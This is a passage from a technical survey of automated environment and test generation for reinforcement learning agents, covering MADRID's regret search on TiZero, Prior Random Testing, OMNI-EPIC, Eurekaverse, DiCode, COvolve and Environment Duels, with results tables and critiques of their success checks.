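2. It picks a stored level together with its reference policy.
3. It moves the players and the ball by small random amounts.
4. It estimates TiZero's regret on the new level, using the same reference policy.
5. It finds the cell that now contains the ball and stores the new level there if the cell is empty or holds a level with lower regret.

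This kind of search, called MAP-Elites, resembles ACCEL's editing of stored levels, but the agent does not learn from it. A level competes only with others in its cell, which have the ball in the same part of the pitch, so variants of one position cannot take over the archive.

To estimate regret, MADRID plays the level twice against TiZero, once with the reference policy in charge of the other team and once with a copy of TiZero in charge:

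$$\text{Regret} \approx V(\text{reference}, \text{TiZero}) - V(\text{TiZero}, \text{TiZero})$$

V is 1 if the first-named policy scores, −1 if it concedes and 0 if there is no goal. The next table shows some possible outcomes.

| Reference policy against TiZero | TiZero against its copy | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | No goal | 1 |
| No goal | Concedes | 1 |
| Scores | Concedes | 2 |
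| Concedes | Concedes | 0 |
| No goal | Scores | −1 |

The simulator is partly random, so Samvelyan and colleagues averaged results over four repetitions. They did three runs for each reference policy, each taking about 8.5 days on one graphics processor, for a total of about 1,300 processor-days.

On entirely random positions, the average regret was slightly below zero, as expected if TiZero is generally the strongest player. MADRID found positions with high regret all over the pitch. On about 90% of the positions it found, a nominally weaker reference policy did better than TiZero, and the reference policies scored against TiZero about 70% of the time. A version that kept the archive but filled it only with new random positions did almost as well at first and then fell behind, so making small changes to positions already found did help.

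Samvelyan and colleagues watched the highest-scoring levels and identified 11 kinds of mistake. In attack, TiZero passed to teammates who were clearly offside, shot from narrow angles, hesitated in front of goal, ignored better-placed teammates and missed balls it could have reached. Its players always sprinted, which made their shots less accurate. In defence, they tried to block opponents instead of tackling them, and a slow-moving attacker could walk past three of them and score. Sometimes the whole team ran the wrong way and left one attacker without support. At other times, the player with the ball ran back and forth or shot into their own goal.

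The regret figures are probably somewhat too high, because the archive keeps the highest estimates and so tends to contain levels where the reference policy was lucky. Suppose TiZero and the reference policy would each score in half of all attempts from some position and never concede. The true difference between them is zero, but four repetitions will give an estimate of 0.5 or more about 14% of the time. Luck is a less likely explanation for mistakes that recur across many levels, such as constant sprinting.

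### When a weaker policy does better

If a reference policy does better than TiZero from the same position against the same opponent, TiZero's failure was avoidable, unless the difference is due to luck. PAIRED's antagonist serves the same purpose. The reference policy may be much worse overall, as long as it does better on that level. Most of the reference policies are earlier versions of TiZero with the same design and inputs, so avoiding the mistake does not require a better network or more information. The regret estimate is also a lower bound on true regret, apart from chance, because the best possible policy would do at least as well as the reference.

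This approach can also find positions where TiZero always fails, which would have a learnability score of zero. The reference policy's play helps developers understand TiZero's mistakes. In one pair of recordings, TiZero passes to an offside player and gives away a free kick, while the reference policy keeps the ball, runs toward the goal and scores.

A failure that is avoidable on one level may be harder to avoid in general. An early version of TiZero that shot whenever it could would look better than the final version in positions where shooting was right, even if the same habit lost it most matches. Retraining TiZero to shoot in those positions could make it play worse in others. Samvelyan and colleagues leave retraining on the levels they found to future work, so it is unknown how many of the mistakes TiZero could unlearn without getting worse elsewhere.

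If every reference policy also fails, the estimated regret is zero or negative, and MADRID discards the level or gives it a low score. Like PAIRED, it misses any avoidable failure that all its policies share. Using 51 policies reduces the problem, but 48 of them come from a single training run and probably share many weaknesses with the final TiZero. A tactic that TiZero never learned during that run would be missing from all 48. Later versions of TiZero revealed larger regrets than earlier ones, which suggests that stronger reference policies would reveal even larger ones.

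Reference policies from a different source could help, even if they are weak. Samvelyan and colleagues cite an attack on KataGo, a leading Go program. Researchers trained opponents to exploit KataGo, and these opponents won more than 97% of their games against it, even though amateurs could easily beat them.

### Testing the hardest cases first

Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, argue that a task's description is often enough to locate many failures. For example, a pole on a cart is harder to balance if it starts tilted and moving, and a lander is harder to control after a strong push. Their method, Prior Random Testing (PRT), tests such cases first and spreads the tests evenly over the possible starting conditions. It uses no rewards, training records or predictor.

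PRT places each new test as far as possible from the nearest earlier one, one parameter at a time. Suppose a parameter runs from 0 to 1 and has been tested at 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. PRT tests 1 next, because it is 0.3 from the nearest test, while 0.5 is only 0.2 away. This rule favours extreme values, which are often the hardest. If the hardest cases are in the middle of the range, the tester rearranges the scale so that PRT starts there.

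Lin and colleagues compared PRT with random testing and four other methods on agents that failed in fewer than 0.3% of random tests. MDPFuzz and CureFuzz modify earlier tests, guided largely by low rewards. Like MADRID, QD uses MAP-Elites, but it relies on rewards instead of regret. G-Model trains a generative model to produce tests. The table shows the number of tests before the first failure, averaged over 20 runs.

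| Method | Cart and pole | Lunar lander | Mountain car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRT | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| QD | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| G-Model | 658 | 836 | over 96,000 | 4,008 |

PRT needed fewer tests than random testing in all four environments, and the differences are statistically significant. The more elaborate methods often did worse than random testing. With the cart and pole, every successful episode earns the same reward of 500, so a search cannot use rewards to identify which successes were close to failure. With the lunar lander, some easy starts earn low rewards and mislead the search.

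In the mountain car task, where a weak car must build up speed to climb a hill, low rewards surround the failures, and MDPFuzz found one after 96 tests, not counting the 2,000 successful episodes it needed as preparation. PRT did less well here because Lin and colleagues had guessed the location of the hardest starts slightly wrong, but it still beat random testing. With the humanoid, which has 47 parameters instead of two or four, PRT's lead over CureFuzz and QD was not statistically significant.

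These results make testing the extremes a quick baseline for slower searches. A search that takes days should find failures that this baseline misses, or find them with fewer runs of the agent. Searches trained on an agent's past failures may well do so. For a humanoid, the predictor of Uesato and colleagues found a failure with about 3,100 times fewer episodes than random testing, while PRT needed only 2.4 times fewer. The size of this difference is only suggestive, because the agents and tasks were different and Lin and colleagues did not include such predictors in their comparison.

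The comparison also stops at the first failure. Lin and colleagues note that once QD finds one failure, it finds many more, though these tend to be close together. They mapped the failures of nine agents in the three simpler environments and found large clusters in the hard regions across different learning algorithms. They also found isolated failures elsewhere, which PRT can reach only through its even coverage. These isolated failures may be more informative, since developers would probably have checked the extremes anyway.

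PRT depends on limits that people set by hand, much like the caps on worst-case adversaries. If a tester allows the pole to start with too much speed, the extreme cases become impossible, and PRT will test those first. Lin and colleagues report verifying that the hardest cases within their limits were solvable. They also published stronger agents for the three simpler environments so others can check that every failure there was avoidable. PRT would help less with mazes, which have no single measure of difficulty.

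### Whether an improbable failure matters

An avoidable failure may still be too improbable to matter. Suppose a search finds that an agent always fails on one kind of start, which occurs once in 10 million episodes, and fails 10% of the time on another, which occurs once in 1,000. If a better policy would always succeed on both, the regret is 1 on the first and 0.1 on the second. A search for regret ranks the first higher, but the second causes 1,000 times as many failures.

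Uesato and colleagues deal with this by drawing every test from the environment's own distribution and weighting each failure by how common its starting condition is. This gives the carmaker the failure rate it needs, but the rate's accuracy depends on how well the distribution matches real use. The humanoid's rate of one fall in 110,000 episodes applies to poses the simulator generates, and a robot at work might get into difficult poses much more often.

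MADRID has no such distribution. It scatters the players over the pitch and then moves them to wherever TiZero does worst, so the resulting positions may never occur in a match. Samvelyan and colleagues do not report how often TiZero makes the same mistakes in full matches. Samvelyan's thesis defends regret on other grounds, arguing that it is better for an agent to perform consistently than to excel in some settings and fail catastrophically in others, especially where conditions are unpredictable. This is a good argument when nobody knows which levels are likely, but it gives developers who do know no reason to treat a level that will almost never occur like a common one.

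Biagiola and Tonella argue that the failures they found could realistically occur in operation because the agents were able to learn to avoid them. But whether a level can be solved doesn't affect how likely it is to occur. The limits on their generators are better evidence, since every configuration had to follow the same rules as the training configurations. A search can still converge on combinations that the rules allow but that are extremely rare.

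Lin and colleagues reply that even rare failures can be disastrous, and mention a Tesla robotaxi that hit a parked car. Severity does matter as much as frequency, but parked cars are common, so the example is weak evidence about failures that happen only in strange conditions. They also treat every starting condition within the chosen limits as equally important, although the extremes they try first may be the least common in practice.

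An improbable level can still reveal a common weakness. If TiZero passes to offside players because it has never learned the offside rule, the mistake will make it score fewer goals in ordinary matches too. Testers could check this by gradually moving the players towards positions recorded in real matches and seeing whether TiZero still makes the pass.

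## OMNI-EPIC and language models that write environments, 2023 to 2026

The generators described so far can vary only the features their designers provided. ACCEL can add a wall or move a goal, and POET can widen a gap, but neither can introduce a drawbridge or a ball to kick unless a programmer has built one in. A language model can write a new environment as code, with its own objects, rules and rewards. This allows far more kinds of environment, but many are broken, impossible or pointless, so the generator needs a good way to choose among them.

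### Learnable tasks that are not worth learning

Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) argued in *OMNI* that difficulty alone is a poor guide for choosing tasks when the supply is endless. A generator that looks only for learnable tasks could have a robot rearrange silverware in slightly different ways forever, because each arrangement is learnable. Researchers had tried to define what makes a task interesting with formulas, such as rewards for novelty, but an agent can satisfy such a formula with many trivial variations. Zhang and colleagues instead used a language model to judge which tasks are interesting, because these models learn from text in which people often say what they find interesting or boring.

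OMNI (Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness) combines this judgement with learning progress, the recent change in the agent's success rate on a task:

$$\text{Learning progress} = \left|p_{\text{recent}} - p_{\text{gradual}}\right|$$

Both terms are running averages of the success rate, but $p_{\text{gradual}}$ responds more slowly to new results. OMNI first adjusts them to give more weight to changes at low success rates. The score rises when the agent improves or forgets. Unlike learnability, it stays near zero when success depends purely on luck, because the success rate then barely changes.

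OMNI gives the language model the tasks the agent already does well, and the model predicts which of the others people would find interesting. OMNI then multiplies the sampling weights of the boring tasks by 0.001. If one interesting task and 90 boring ones started with equal weights, the interesting task's share of training would rise from about 1% to about 92%.

Zhang and colleagues tested OMNI in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, and in BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions. In Crafter, they mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring ones (such as collecting several pieces of wood instead of one) and 1,023 that the agent always failed. The table shows the median number of tasks learned across ten runs, where a task counts as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time.

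| Training method | Crafter, interesting tasks | Crafter, all tasks | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Learning progress | 9 | 55 | 4 |
| OMNI | 14 | 82 | 8 |

OMNI's agents even learned more of the boring tasks, probably because these need the same skills as the interesting ones. In both environments, OMNI did almost as well as a version with ideal judgments of which tasks are interesting.

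However, Zhang and colleagues had decided which tasks were boring when they designed them. In further tests, the boring tasks were interesting ones combined or reworded, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood", and OMNI again did best. These tests show that a language model can recognise repetition, which is easier than predicting which of two new skills will be more useful later.

In a simulated kitchen, GPT-4 generated the tasks itself and wrote code to check whether each was completed, for example whether the potato ended up sliced. The kitchen and its objects stayed the same.

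### The OMNI-EPIC loop

Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, let the language model write the surroundings and the reward as well. EPIC stands for Environments Programmed in Code. The programs are in Python and run in PyBullet, a physics simulator. In the main experiments, the agent controls a simulated R2-D2 robot that can drive, turn and jump. It can push objects but not lift them. The system works as follows:

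1. It keeps an archive of tasks that agents have learned and tasks that they have failed. The archive starts with three descriptions: crossing a bridge with gaps, climbing stairs and kicking a ball into a goal.
2. It picks an archived task at random and retrieves the most similar ones, up to five learned and five failed. A language model, Claude 3 Opus, reads these and describes a new task that should be both interesting and learnable.
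3. Claude 3 Opus turns the description into a program. The code sets up the scene, moves its objects, calculates the reward, ends the episode and checks for success.
4. If the program does not run, the model receives the error message and tries to repair the code. After five failed repairs, the system discards the task.
5. A second model, GPT-4o, compares the new task with the ten most similar tasks in the archive. If it finds the new one uninteresting, the system discards it.
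6. An agent trains on the task for 2 million time steps, which takes about an hour on two graphics processors. It starts from the policy for the most similar task already learned.
7. The success function checks whether the trained agent has completed the task. If so, the task enters the archive as learned.
8. If not, a language model rewrites the environment, for example by simplifying the scene or changing the reward, and an agent tries again. The experiments allowed one rewrite per task. If the agent still fails, the task enters the archive as failed.

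OMNI-EPIC needs the second interest check because the model that proposes a task receives only a small part of the archive. Faldor and colleagues compare the process to a researcher getting an idea after reading a few papers and then searching the literature to see whether it is new.

### One task through the loop

In one run, agents learned to cross the original bridge with gaps and then a bridge whose segments moved up and down. The model then combined the two in a new task, where the start and end platforms are 25 metres apart. Six coloured segments lie between them, each 3 metres long, with gaps of 1 metre. Every segment rises and falls by up to a metre in a two-second cycle, slightly out of step with its neighbours.

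At each time step, the reward code gives the robot 1 point if it is higher than the platforms' surface and subtracts 1 point if it is not. It also rewards the robot for its speed toward the far platform. The episode ends if the robot falls. Training continued from the policy for the bridge with moving segments, and the agent learned the task.

The program runs, but it doesn't quite match its description. The last moving segment overlaps the end platform by a metre. Also, according to the description, the robot succeeds when it reaches the platform, but the code requires it to come within 25 centimetres of the centre of a platform 3 metres wide. That limit is half the platform's thickness, but half its width would have made sense. The agent passed anyway, perhaps because the reward drew it towards the centre. A less precise agent could have crossed the bridge and still counted as a failure.

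### Results with and without training

To show more tasks, Faldor and colleagues ran 200 iterations without training any agents and assumed that every task could be learned. The three starting tasks had no moving scenery, but many of the new ones did. The new tasks included kicking a ball past a moving goalkeeper, riding a conveyor belt and dodging balls fired from the edge of an arena.

This run shows that the model can propose varied tasks, but not that the robot could do them. According to the model's instructions, the robot cannot pick up, carry or stack objects, yet some of the tasks involve stacking dishes or lifting a ball. One task is to pick up debris on a building site and place it in bins. The code counts debris as picked up when the robot touches it and as placed when it touches the right bin. The robot may therefore only need to push the debris, so the coded task is easier than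 the described one.

Faldor and colleagues tested the main components by comparing the full system with two reduced versions, or ablations: one without the archive, and one that did not ask for interesting tasks and skipped the second interest check. They converted every task into a point on a map, divided the map into cells and counted the occupied cells. In runs with simulated learning, the full system filled significantly more cells than either ablation. In shorter runs with real training, the differences were not always significant.

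OMNI-EPIC also measured progress by counting tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard, that the system eventually solved, and that a language model judged interesting. The full system again did significantly better across five runs. This measure is partly circular, because a language model had already screened the full system's tasks for interest, and the interest criterion rejected none of the tasks that system learned. But the full system also led when the count ignored interest, so the circularity doesn't explain the whole result.

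In the run with real training that Faldor and colleagues describe in detail, agents learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and GPT-4o judged 1 uninteresting. Across five runs, agents learned a median of 63% of tasks, compared with 37% when they trained on the same tasks from scratch. Skills from earlier tasks therefore helped with later ones.

Other ablations changed the model's input for proposing tasks. Faldor and colleagues illustrate each with a single run, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

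| Version | Tasks learned |
|---|---|
| Full system | 16 |
| No failed tasks among the examples | 7 |
| Examples chosen at random, not by similarity | 5 |
| No request for learnable tasks | 0 |

Without the failed examples, the model proposed tasks similar to those the agents had already failed. The last row suggests that a generator can produce levels its agents cannot solve even when it isn't rewarded for their failures. Asking for interesting tasks without mentioning difficulty may be enough. But the prompt for that version also asked for rich scenes with many different objects, which probably made the tasks harder.

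### When the success check is wrong

Everything in the archive depends on the success function, which the language model writes along with the environment. Faldor and colleagues had 50 people watch videos of the robot and decide whether it had completed its task. They agreed with the success function 72.7% of the time. For comparison, if people and the function each called 70% of the videos successes but did so independently, they would agree 58% of the time. Some disagreements may be the viewers' mistakes, but the published code also contains clear errors:

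- In one task, the robot must push a cube into a target zone. The code measures the robot's distance from the target instead of the cube's, so the robot can pass by driving there alone.
- In another, the robot must push a box to a wall, climb onto the box and jump on top of the wall. Any contact with the wall counts as success.
- A dodging task requires the robot to avoid balls for 60 seconds, according to its description. The code requires only 16.

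None of these errors stops a program from running, so the repair step cannot catch them. If a check is too lenient, an unsolved task enters the archive as learned, and later agents may start from the policy trained on it. An overly strict check, like the one for the bridge, can mark a solvable task as failed and steer the generator away from similar tasks. Current models would probably make fewer of these mistakes than the older ones used in these experiments.

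Even when the check is correct, an agent may fail because the task is impossible, because the agent needs longer training or because the reward encourages the wrong behavior. Faldor and colleagues attribute some failures to unsuitable rewards and incorrect environments. The archive doesn't separate failed tasks by cause.

OMNI-EPIC was designed to generate learnable tasks, not to search for failures. It gives no reward for making an agent fail, unlike the systems that reward a language model for defeating an agent. After an agent failed to push a box across a moving bridge, for example, later platform-crossing tasks left out the pushing. Leaving it out makes sense for training, but a tester would want to investigate the failure further.

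The learned tasks could still be used to test other agents that control the same robot. As with POET's solved courses, each task has been completed by an agent, so it is known to be possible if the success check is right. Each agent specializes in one task, and Faldor and colleagues did not test how well it would do on others. The experiments therefore show that the system can keep producing tasks that some agent can learn, but not that training on those tasks would produce a generally capable agent.

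Using a language model to judge which tasks are interesting could also help with testing, because a search for failures often returns many versions of the same one. The model could pick out failures that look different from each other. But an interesting task may still be irrelevant to how the agent will be used.

### Eurekaverse and robot parkour

Later systems used the language model more narrowly. *Eurekaverse* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, to cross obstacle courses. GPT-4o writes Python code that sets the height of the ground at every point and places eight goals for the robot to reach in order, but it does not write the reward. The survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026) groups Eurekaverse with methods in which a language model writes the reward, environment or curriculum and reinforcement learning then uses it to train a policy.

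Eurekaverse trains eight agents in parallel, each on its own set of courses, then tests them all on every course generated so far and selects the best agent. GPT-4o receives the courses that agent trained on, along with its success rates and other statistics, and writes new variations. The next eight agents start mainly from the best policy, and the cycle runs five times. A full run took about 24 hours on eight GPUs and cost about $15 in GPT-4o fees.

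A simple check rejects courses with extreme heights or height differences, but passing it does not prove that a robot can cross the course. Training a population of agents gives some further protection. An agent trained on mostly impossible courses will probably learn little and lose to the others. An impossible course in the shared test should have little effect on which agent is selected, since all the agents will do badly on it. Eurekaverse can therefore tolerate some unsolvable courses in training without identifying them, but a tester would still need to know which courses are unsolvable.

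Liang and colleagues tested the agents on 20 kinds of course not shown to GPT-4o, each at ten levels of difficulty. On average, agents trained with Eurekaverse reached nearly two more goals than agents trained on human-designed courses. Their performance came close to that of agents trained directly on the test courses. Training on randomly placed ramps and boxes did not improve performance, even though Liang and colleagues chose sizes that a well-trained robot could manage.

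Feedback from the agent was important. When GPT-4o made the courses harder every round without receiving the agent's results, performance rose at first and then fell as the courses stopped matching the agent's ability. Training on a varied set of courses without feedback also worked less well than the full method, as did training only on the first or last round's courses. These comparisons used three runs per method.

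On the real Go1 robot, the Eurekaverse policy jumped gaps of up to 75 cm and climbed boxes more than 50 cm high. It generally did better than the policy trained on human-designed courses. That policy damaged the robot on a ramp, so Liang and colleagues did not complete those trials. The human-designed courses came from earlier work with a robot that had stronger motors, so they may have suited the Go1 less well.

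### Dreaming in Code

DiCode, the method in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, writes levels that prepare an agent for one fixed target, whereas OMNI-EPIC has no particular target. In the experiments, DiCode's target is Craftax, a survival game in which the agent must gather materials and make tools and armour before it can survive on the deeper floors. The open-weight language model Qwen3-235B can change the starting conditions and some of the rules, such as how much damage an enemy does. It sets each level's goal by combining achievements that the game already tracks, so it does not have to write new success checks, which were a major source of errors in OMNI-EPIC.

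DiCode creates a level in four steps:

1. It selects a parent level that the agent solves at least half the time. Any existing children of that level must be ones the agent solves less than a quarter of the time. Among the eligible parents, it favours those with high learnability.
2. The language model reads the parent's description and the agent's results, both on that level and in the real game, and describes a new level.
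3. It writes the code for the new level.
4. The agent plays the level briefly, and DiCode discards the code if it fails to run. It makes no repairs, because they cost more computation than they were worth.

For example, one early level gave the agent workstations and extra equipment so that it could practise making iron armour. Once the agent was good at this, the model wrote a child level that removed this help and broadened the goal. A later level added more enemies.

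A generated level keeps the game's usual rewards and adds a large bonus for reaching its goal. Without the bonus, the agent would collect easy rewards, such as those for eating, and ignore the goal. Its success rate would be low, and the language model would wrongly treat the level as too hard. The same error could occur in a search for failures if an agent's reward doesn't depend enough on completing the task.

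Agents trained with each method for 2 billion time steps in eight runs. DiCode's agents reached an average return of 48.6 on new Craftax worlds, about 17% above the 41.6 of the best comparison method, ordinary training with no curriculum. They defeated two kinds of late-game enemy in 15% and 11% of episodes, while no other method's agents defeated either. The comparison methods also included PLR and Sampling For Learnability, which could choose different maps but not change the starting equipment or the rules. Neither scored higher than ordinary training, so choosing among maps brought no benefit here.

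The next table shows what happened when the researchers changed parts of DiCode, with five runs for each changed version.

| Version | Average return |
|---|---|
| Full DiCode | 48.6 |
| Parent level chosen at random | 46.4 |
| Language model with 80 billion parameters | 45.9 |
| Language model with 30 billion parameters | 44.4 |
| Language model sets only the goals | 42.8 |
| Language model sees neither the parent level nor the agent's results | 41.1 |

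Writing levels without feedback did no better than ordinary training, and it was not enough in Eurekaverse either. Most of the benefit also disappeared when the model could set goals but not change the world. Choosing parents at random lowered the average return only slightly, but the agents then defeated the two late-game enemies in less than 1% of episodes. Larger language models produced better curricula.

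The agent's average success rate on its training levels stayed near 50% throughout, where learnability is highest. DiCode also measures progress in the real game, which provides independent evidence that the levels are useful. OMNI-EPIC lacks such evidence. But the features that make these levels good for training can make them poor tests. If the model has given the agent free armour or weakened an enemy, success does not show that the agent could win the same fight in the real game. The agent may also fail against a strengthened enemy in a way that could never happen in the real game. To use such a generator for testing, developers would have to keep the game's rules and allow only starting conditions that the agent could reach in ordinary play.

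## Language models that write environments to defeat a solver, 2026

Several systems published in 2026 use a language model to write levels meant to make the agent fail, whereas OMNI-EPIC and DiCode use one to write levels that the agent can learn from. Because the model writes code, it can make a level impossible in many ways, often by accident, so each system needs some protection against this.

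Yeo, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026) sketched one such system in *Towards Adaptive Environment Generation for Training Embodied Agents*. A language model uses a map of the route a navigation agent took through a simulated home to move the furniture in ways meant to lower the agent's reward. If a move would push a chair into a bed, a program stops the chair just before the collision. This prevents overlapping objects, but it doesn't ensure that the agent can still get past them. Yeo and colleagues present the system as a proof of concept and have not yet trained an agent with it.

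### How COvolve chooses the next environment

COvolve goes further and has one language model, GPT-5.2, write both the environments and the policies as Python programs. The policies are ordinary programs, such as route planners, and not neural networks. In Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *COvolve*, each round has four steps:

1. The model writes several modified versions of an existing policy, and COvolve keeps the one that does best in the newest environment.
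2. COvolve runs every policy in every environment for 100 episodes and records the success rates in a table called the payoff matrix.
3. It gives each policy a probability, choosing the probabilities that make the lowest expected success rate in any environment as high as possible. At the start of an episode, the agent draws one policy from this mixture and keeps it until the end.
4. The model writes several modified versions of the newest environment, and COvolve keeps the one in which the mixture has the lowest expected success rate.

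If $m_{ij}$ is the success rate of policy i in environment j, the third step solves

$$p^* = \arg\max_p \min_j \sum_i p_i\, m_{ij}$$

The result is the policy player's strategy in a Nash equilibrium of a game where one player picks a policy and the other picks an environment. The following example has two policies and two environments.

| Policy | Environment A | Environment B | Lowest success rate |
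|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Policy 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Policy 1 in 40% of episodes, policy 2 in 60% | 0.6 | 0.6 | **0.6** |

Using policy 1 more often would raise success in A but lower it in B, so 0.6 is the highest worst-case success rate a mixture can reach. A single program that recognized its environment and switched to the right policy would succeed at a rate of at least 0.8 in both.

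Suppose the model proposes two new environments. Both policies succeed half the time in the first, so the mixture scores 0.5. In the second, policy 1 succeeds 70% of the time and policy 2 only 20%, so the mixture scores 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.4. COvolve keeps the second because the mixture scores lower there. By this rule, however, an unsolvable environment would be preferred to both, since the mixture would score 0.

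### Results in mazes, 2D navigation and driving

The environments became harder in all three areas that Sygkounas and colleagues tested. The mazes began as empty rooms and grew into large grids with several locked doors, whose keys the agent had to fetch in the right order. In 2D navigation, a disc had to steer around more and more rectangles and through narrow corridors. The driving environments began with empty streets in a simulated town and later included abrupt braking, dense traffic and pedestrians stepping into the road.

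The researchers compared the mixture with two simpler choices, keeping only the newest policy and drawing from all the policies with equal probability. The newest policy tended to get worse in earlier environments, while the mixture retained its performance better. In the main maze run, however, the newest policy was the best single policy on average. Each run produces different environments, so scores can't be meaningfully averaged across runs. The main results therefore come from one run, with a second as a check.

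Tests in standard environments avoid this problem. On three standard mazes, the mixture and the newest policy both scored a perfect 1.00, while the equal mixture scored between 0.62 and 0.86. In a town not used before, the mixture scored 0.71, the newest policy 0.62 and the equal mixture 0.13. With only two runs, the difference between 0.71 and 0.62 could easily be due to chance. Sygkounas and colleagues describe these test environments as much simpler than the ones COvolve wrote.

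Gradual progress mattered, since GPT-5.2 failed when it wrote policies directly for the hardest environment in each area, without the intermediate ones. Standard reinforcement learning also failed in the later environments. One algorithm solved about 69% of episodes in the first maze environment and none in a later one. COvolve's mixture had some success even in the hardest environments, so they were not impossible.

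### Why COvolve needs hand-written checks

COvolve's generator is worst-case because the language model is prompted to minimize the mixture's score. To keep out impossible environments, Sygkounas and colleagues wrote checks for each area and instructed the model not to change them.

In mazes, a search program looks for a route to the goal, accounting for locked doors and keys. If a layout has no solution, the environment generates another, up to 1,000 times. In 2D navigation, a program enlarges every obstacle by the radius of the disc and then checks that a path remains. Driving relies on restrictions rather than a route search. For example, it bans oversized vehicles and traffic that makes a crash unavoidable.

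The checks are most convincing in the mazes, where the agent sees the whole grid. A good enough planner could therefore solve every layout that passes them, which makes the failure rate equal to regret. The driving agent sees only nearby traffic, and other road users can behave unpredictably, so a low score may mean that the policies drive badly or that no driver could have reacted in time.

Sygkounas and colleagues acknowledge that a language model without such constraints can write infeasible environments. For future work, they suggest replacing the hand-written rules with minimax regret and adding stronger checks on variety.

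### Environment Duels and the value of a hint

*Environment Duels* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses hints to show that a task is possible. Nine language models wrote text-based games for one another, each with a hint. The goal was to write a game that capable solvers would fail without the hint and win with it.

The games cover symbolic reasoning, planning, diagnosis, strategy and the control of changing systems. A solver has 24 actions to win. Each of the nine models wrote ten games, then revised them. Every model played all 90 games, including its own, before and after the revisions. They played each version on four seeds, with and without the hint, for a total of 12,960 episodes.

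An author first plans the game and its hint and privately works out a winning strategy. It then writes the code in a separate step. A program checks that the code runs properly, and the author reviews the game in a fresh session. If the author finds the game unfair or impossible, it returns to planning.

Hint lift is the success rate with the hint minus the success rate without it. For a given set of matched attempts, it equals

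$$\text{Hint lift} = \frac{\text{failures turned into successes} - \text{successes turned into failures}}{\text{number of matched pairs}}$$

Suppose a solver wins one of four seeds without the hint and only the other three with it. Its hint lift is (3 − 1)/4, or 50 percentage points.

Jin and colleagues mention PAIRED only as related work, but hint lift has much in common with PAIRED's estimate of regret. The hinted solver corresponds to the antagonist and the unhinted solver to the protagonist. As with PAIRED, a game's author scores zero when both solvers fail, whether the game is impossible or winnable but too hard even with the hint.

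The analogy with PAIRED is limited because a hinted solver has more information than an unhinted one. PAIRED's two agents see the same things, so the antagonist's success shows that the protagonist could have succeeded with the information it had. But if a hint contains a fact that nobody could discover by playing, the unhinted solver's failure was unavoidable even though the hinted solver won. The instructions are meant to prevent this by requiring that every necessary rule be stated or discoverable before an irreversible decision.

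Hints can also mislead solvers. When the strongest models wrote hints, the weakest solvers lost 17.7% of the attempts they had won without help. These hints described a principle and left the solver to work out its consequences. With the hint, weak solvers tended to commit to a plan too early, whereas without it they had won by exploring slowly. A low hint lift can therefore come from a hint that doesn't suit the solver as well as from a poor game.

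### What the authors learned from one round of play

After the first round, each author received summary results and three pairs of recorded attempts. Each pair showed one solver attempting the same seed with and without the hint. The author could then revise its game, its hint or both, but had to keep the basic task and the number of actions. The table shows averages over all authors and solvers.

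| | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Success without the hint | 84.9% | 78.5% |
| Success with the hint | 91.2% | 91.9% |
| Hint lift | 6.3 points | 13.4 points |
| Unhinted failures that the hint turned into successes | 69.6% | 79.0% |

The games became harder, but almost entirely in ways that the hint could overcome. The last row implies that solvers failed both with and without the hint in about 4.6% of matched pairs before the revision and 4.5% after it. Even after the revision, solvers won nearly four-fifths of their attempts without the hint.

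Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol won the most games, but neither ranked above fourth for the difficulty of the games it wrote or above seventh for hint lift. Three smaller models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, took the top three places on both measures, with one tie for third. They ranked third, seventh and fourth as solvers, respectively, and wrote nine of the ten games that Claude Opus 5 lost at least once.

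Jin and colleagues suggest that training explains this. DeepSeek's developers report that they trained their model heavily on tasks and environments built by other agents. The explanation is plausible but untested. Ten games per author are also too few for a precise ranking.

The evidence is weaker for their conclusion that the strongest solvers changed their games least after receiving feedback. GPT-5.6 Sol did leave its games almost unchanged, while Qwen3.8-27B lowered the unhinted success rate by 13.1 points. But across all nine models, the correlation between solving ability and the change in difficulty was only 0.10, indistinguishable from zero.

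The models that wrote the environments also produced similar games. Eight of the nine independently built games around parity (whether a number is odd or even). DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3 each wrote a game about diagnosing a cooling system with unreliable instruments. A search for failures that uses several language models might therefore cover a narrower range than the number of models suggests.

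### Games that were winnable but unfair

Jin and colleagues audited the 3 of 360 game-seed combinations that all nine models failed in at least one condition. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each examined the code and the recorded attempts and found a winning sequence of actions for all three. Both models still judged all three invalid, as did a manual review.

One of the three environments was a delivery game in which the player needed the deadlines to plan but saw them only after making the deliveries. The other two were seeds of one game, whose code changed the temperature in a way that did not match the stated rule. A player could win by luck or by reading the code, but not by reasoning from the rules. A check that looks only for a winning sequence would have accepted all three.

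A filter based on hint lift would also have accepted these three games, even though failures without the hint were least informative there. No model won any of the three without the hint. With it, eight of the nine models won the delivery game and four won each of the other two, giving hint lifts of 89, 44 and 44 points, far above the average of 13.4.

Jin and colleagues excluded the three cases from their results, but the audit probably missed others. Nobody examined an unfair game if a single solver happened to win it in each condition. Jin and colleagues also kept the other two seeds of the faulty temperature game, although all four seeds run the same code.

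### Whether hint lift predicts good training

In a separate experiment, Jin and colleagues tested whether games with high hint lift are good for training. They trained four copies of Qwen3.8-27B without hints, each on 200 new games by a single author, and then tested the copies on five benchmarks of mathematics, coding, reasoning and tool use. The table compares each copy's average gain with the hint lift that Qwen3.8-27B had shown on the same author's games in the duels.

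| Author of the training games | Hint lift before training | Average benchmark gain |
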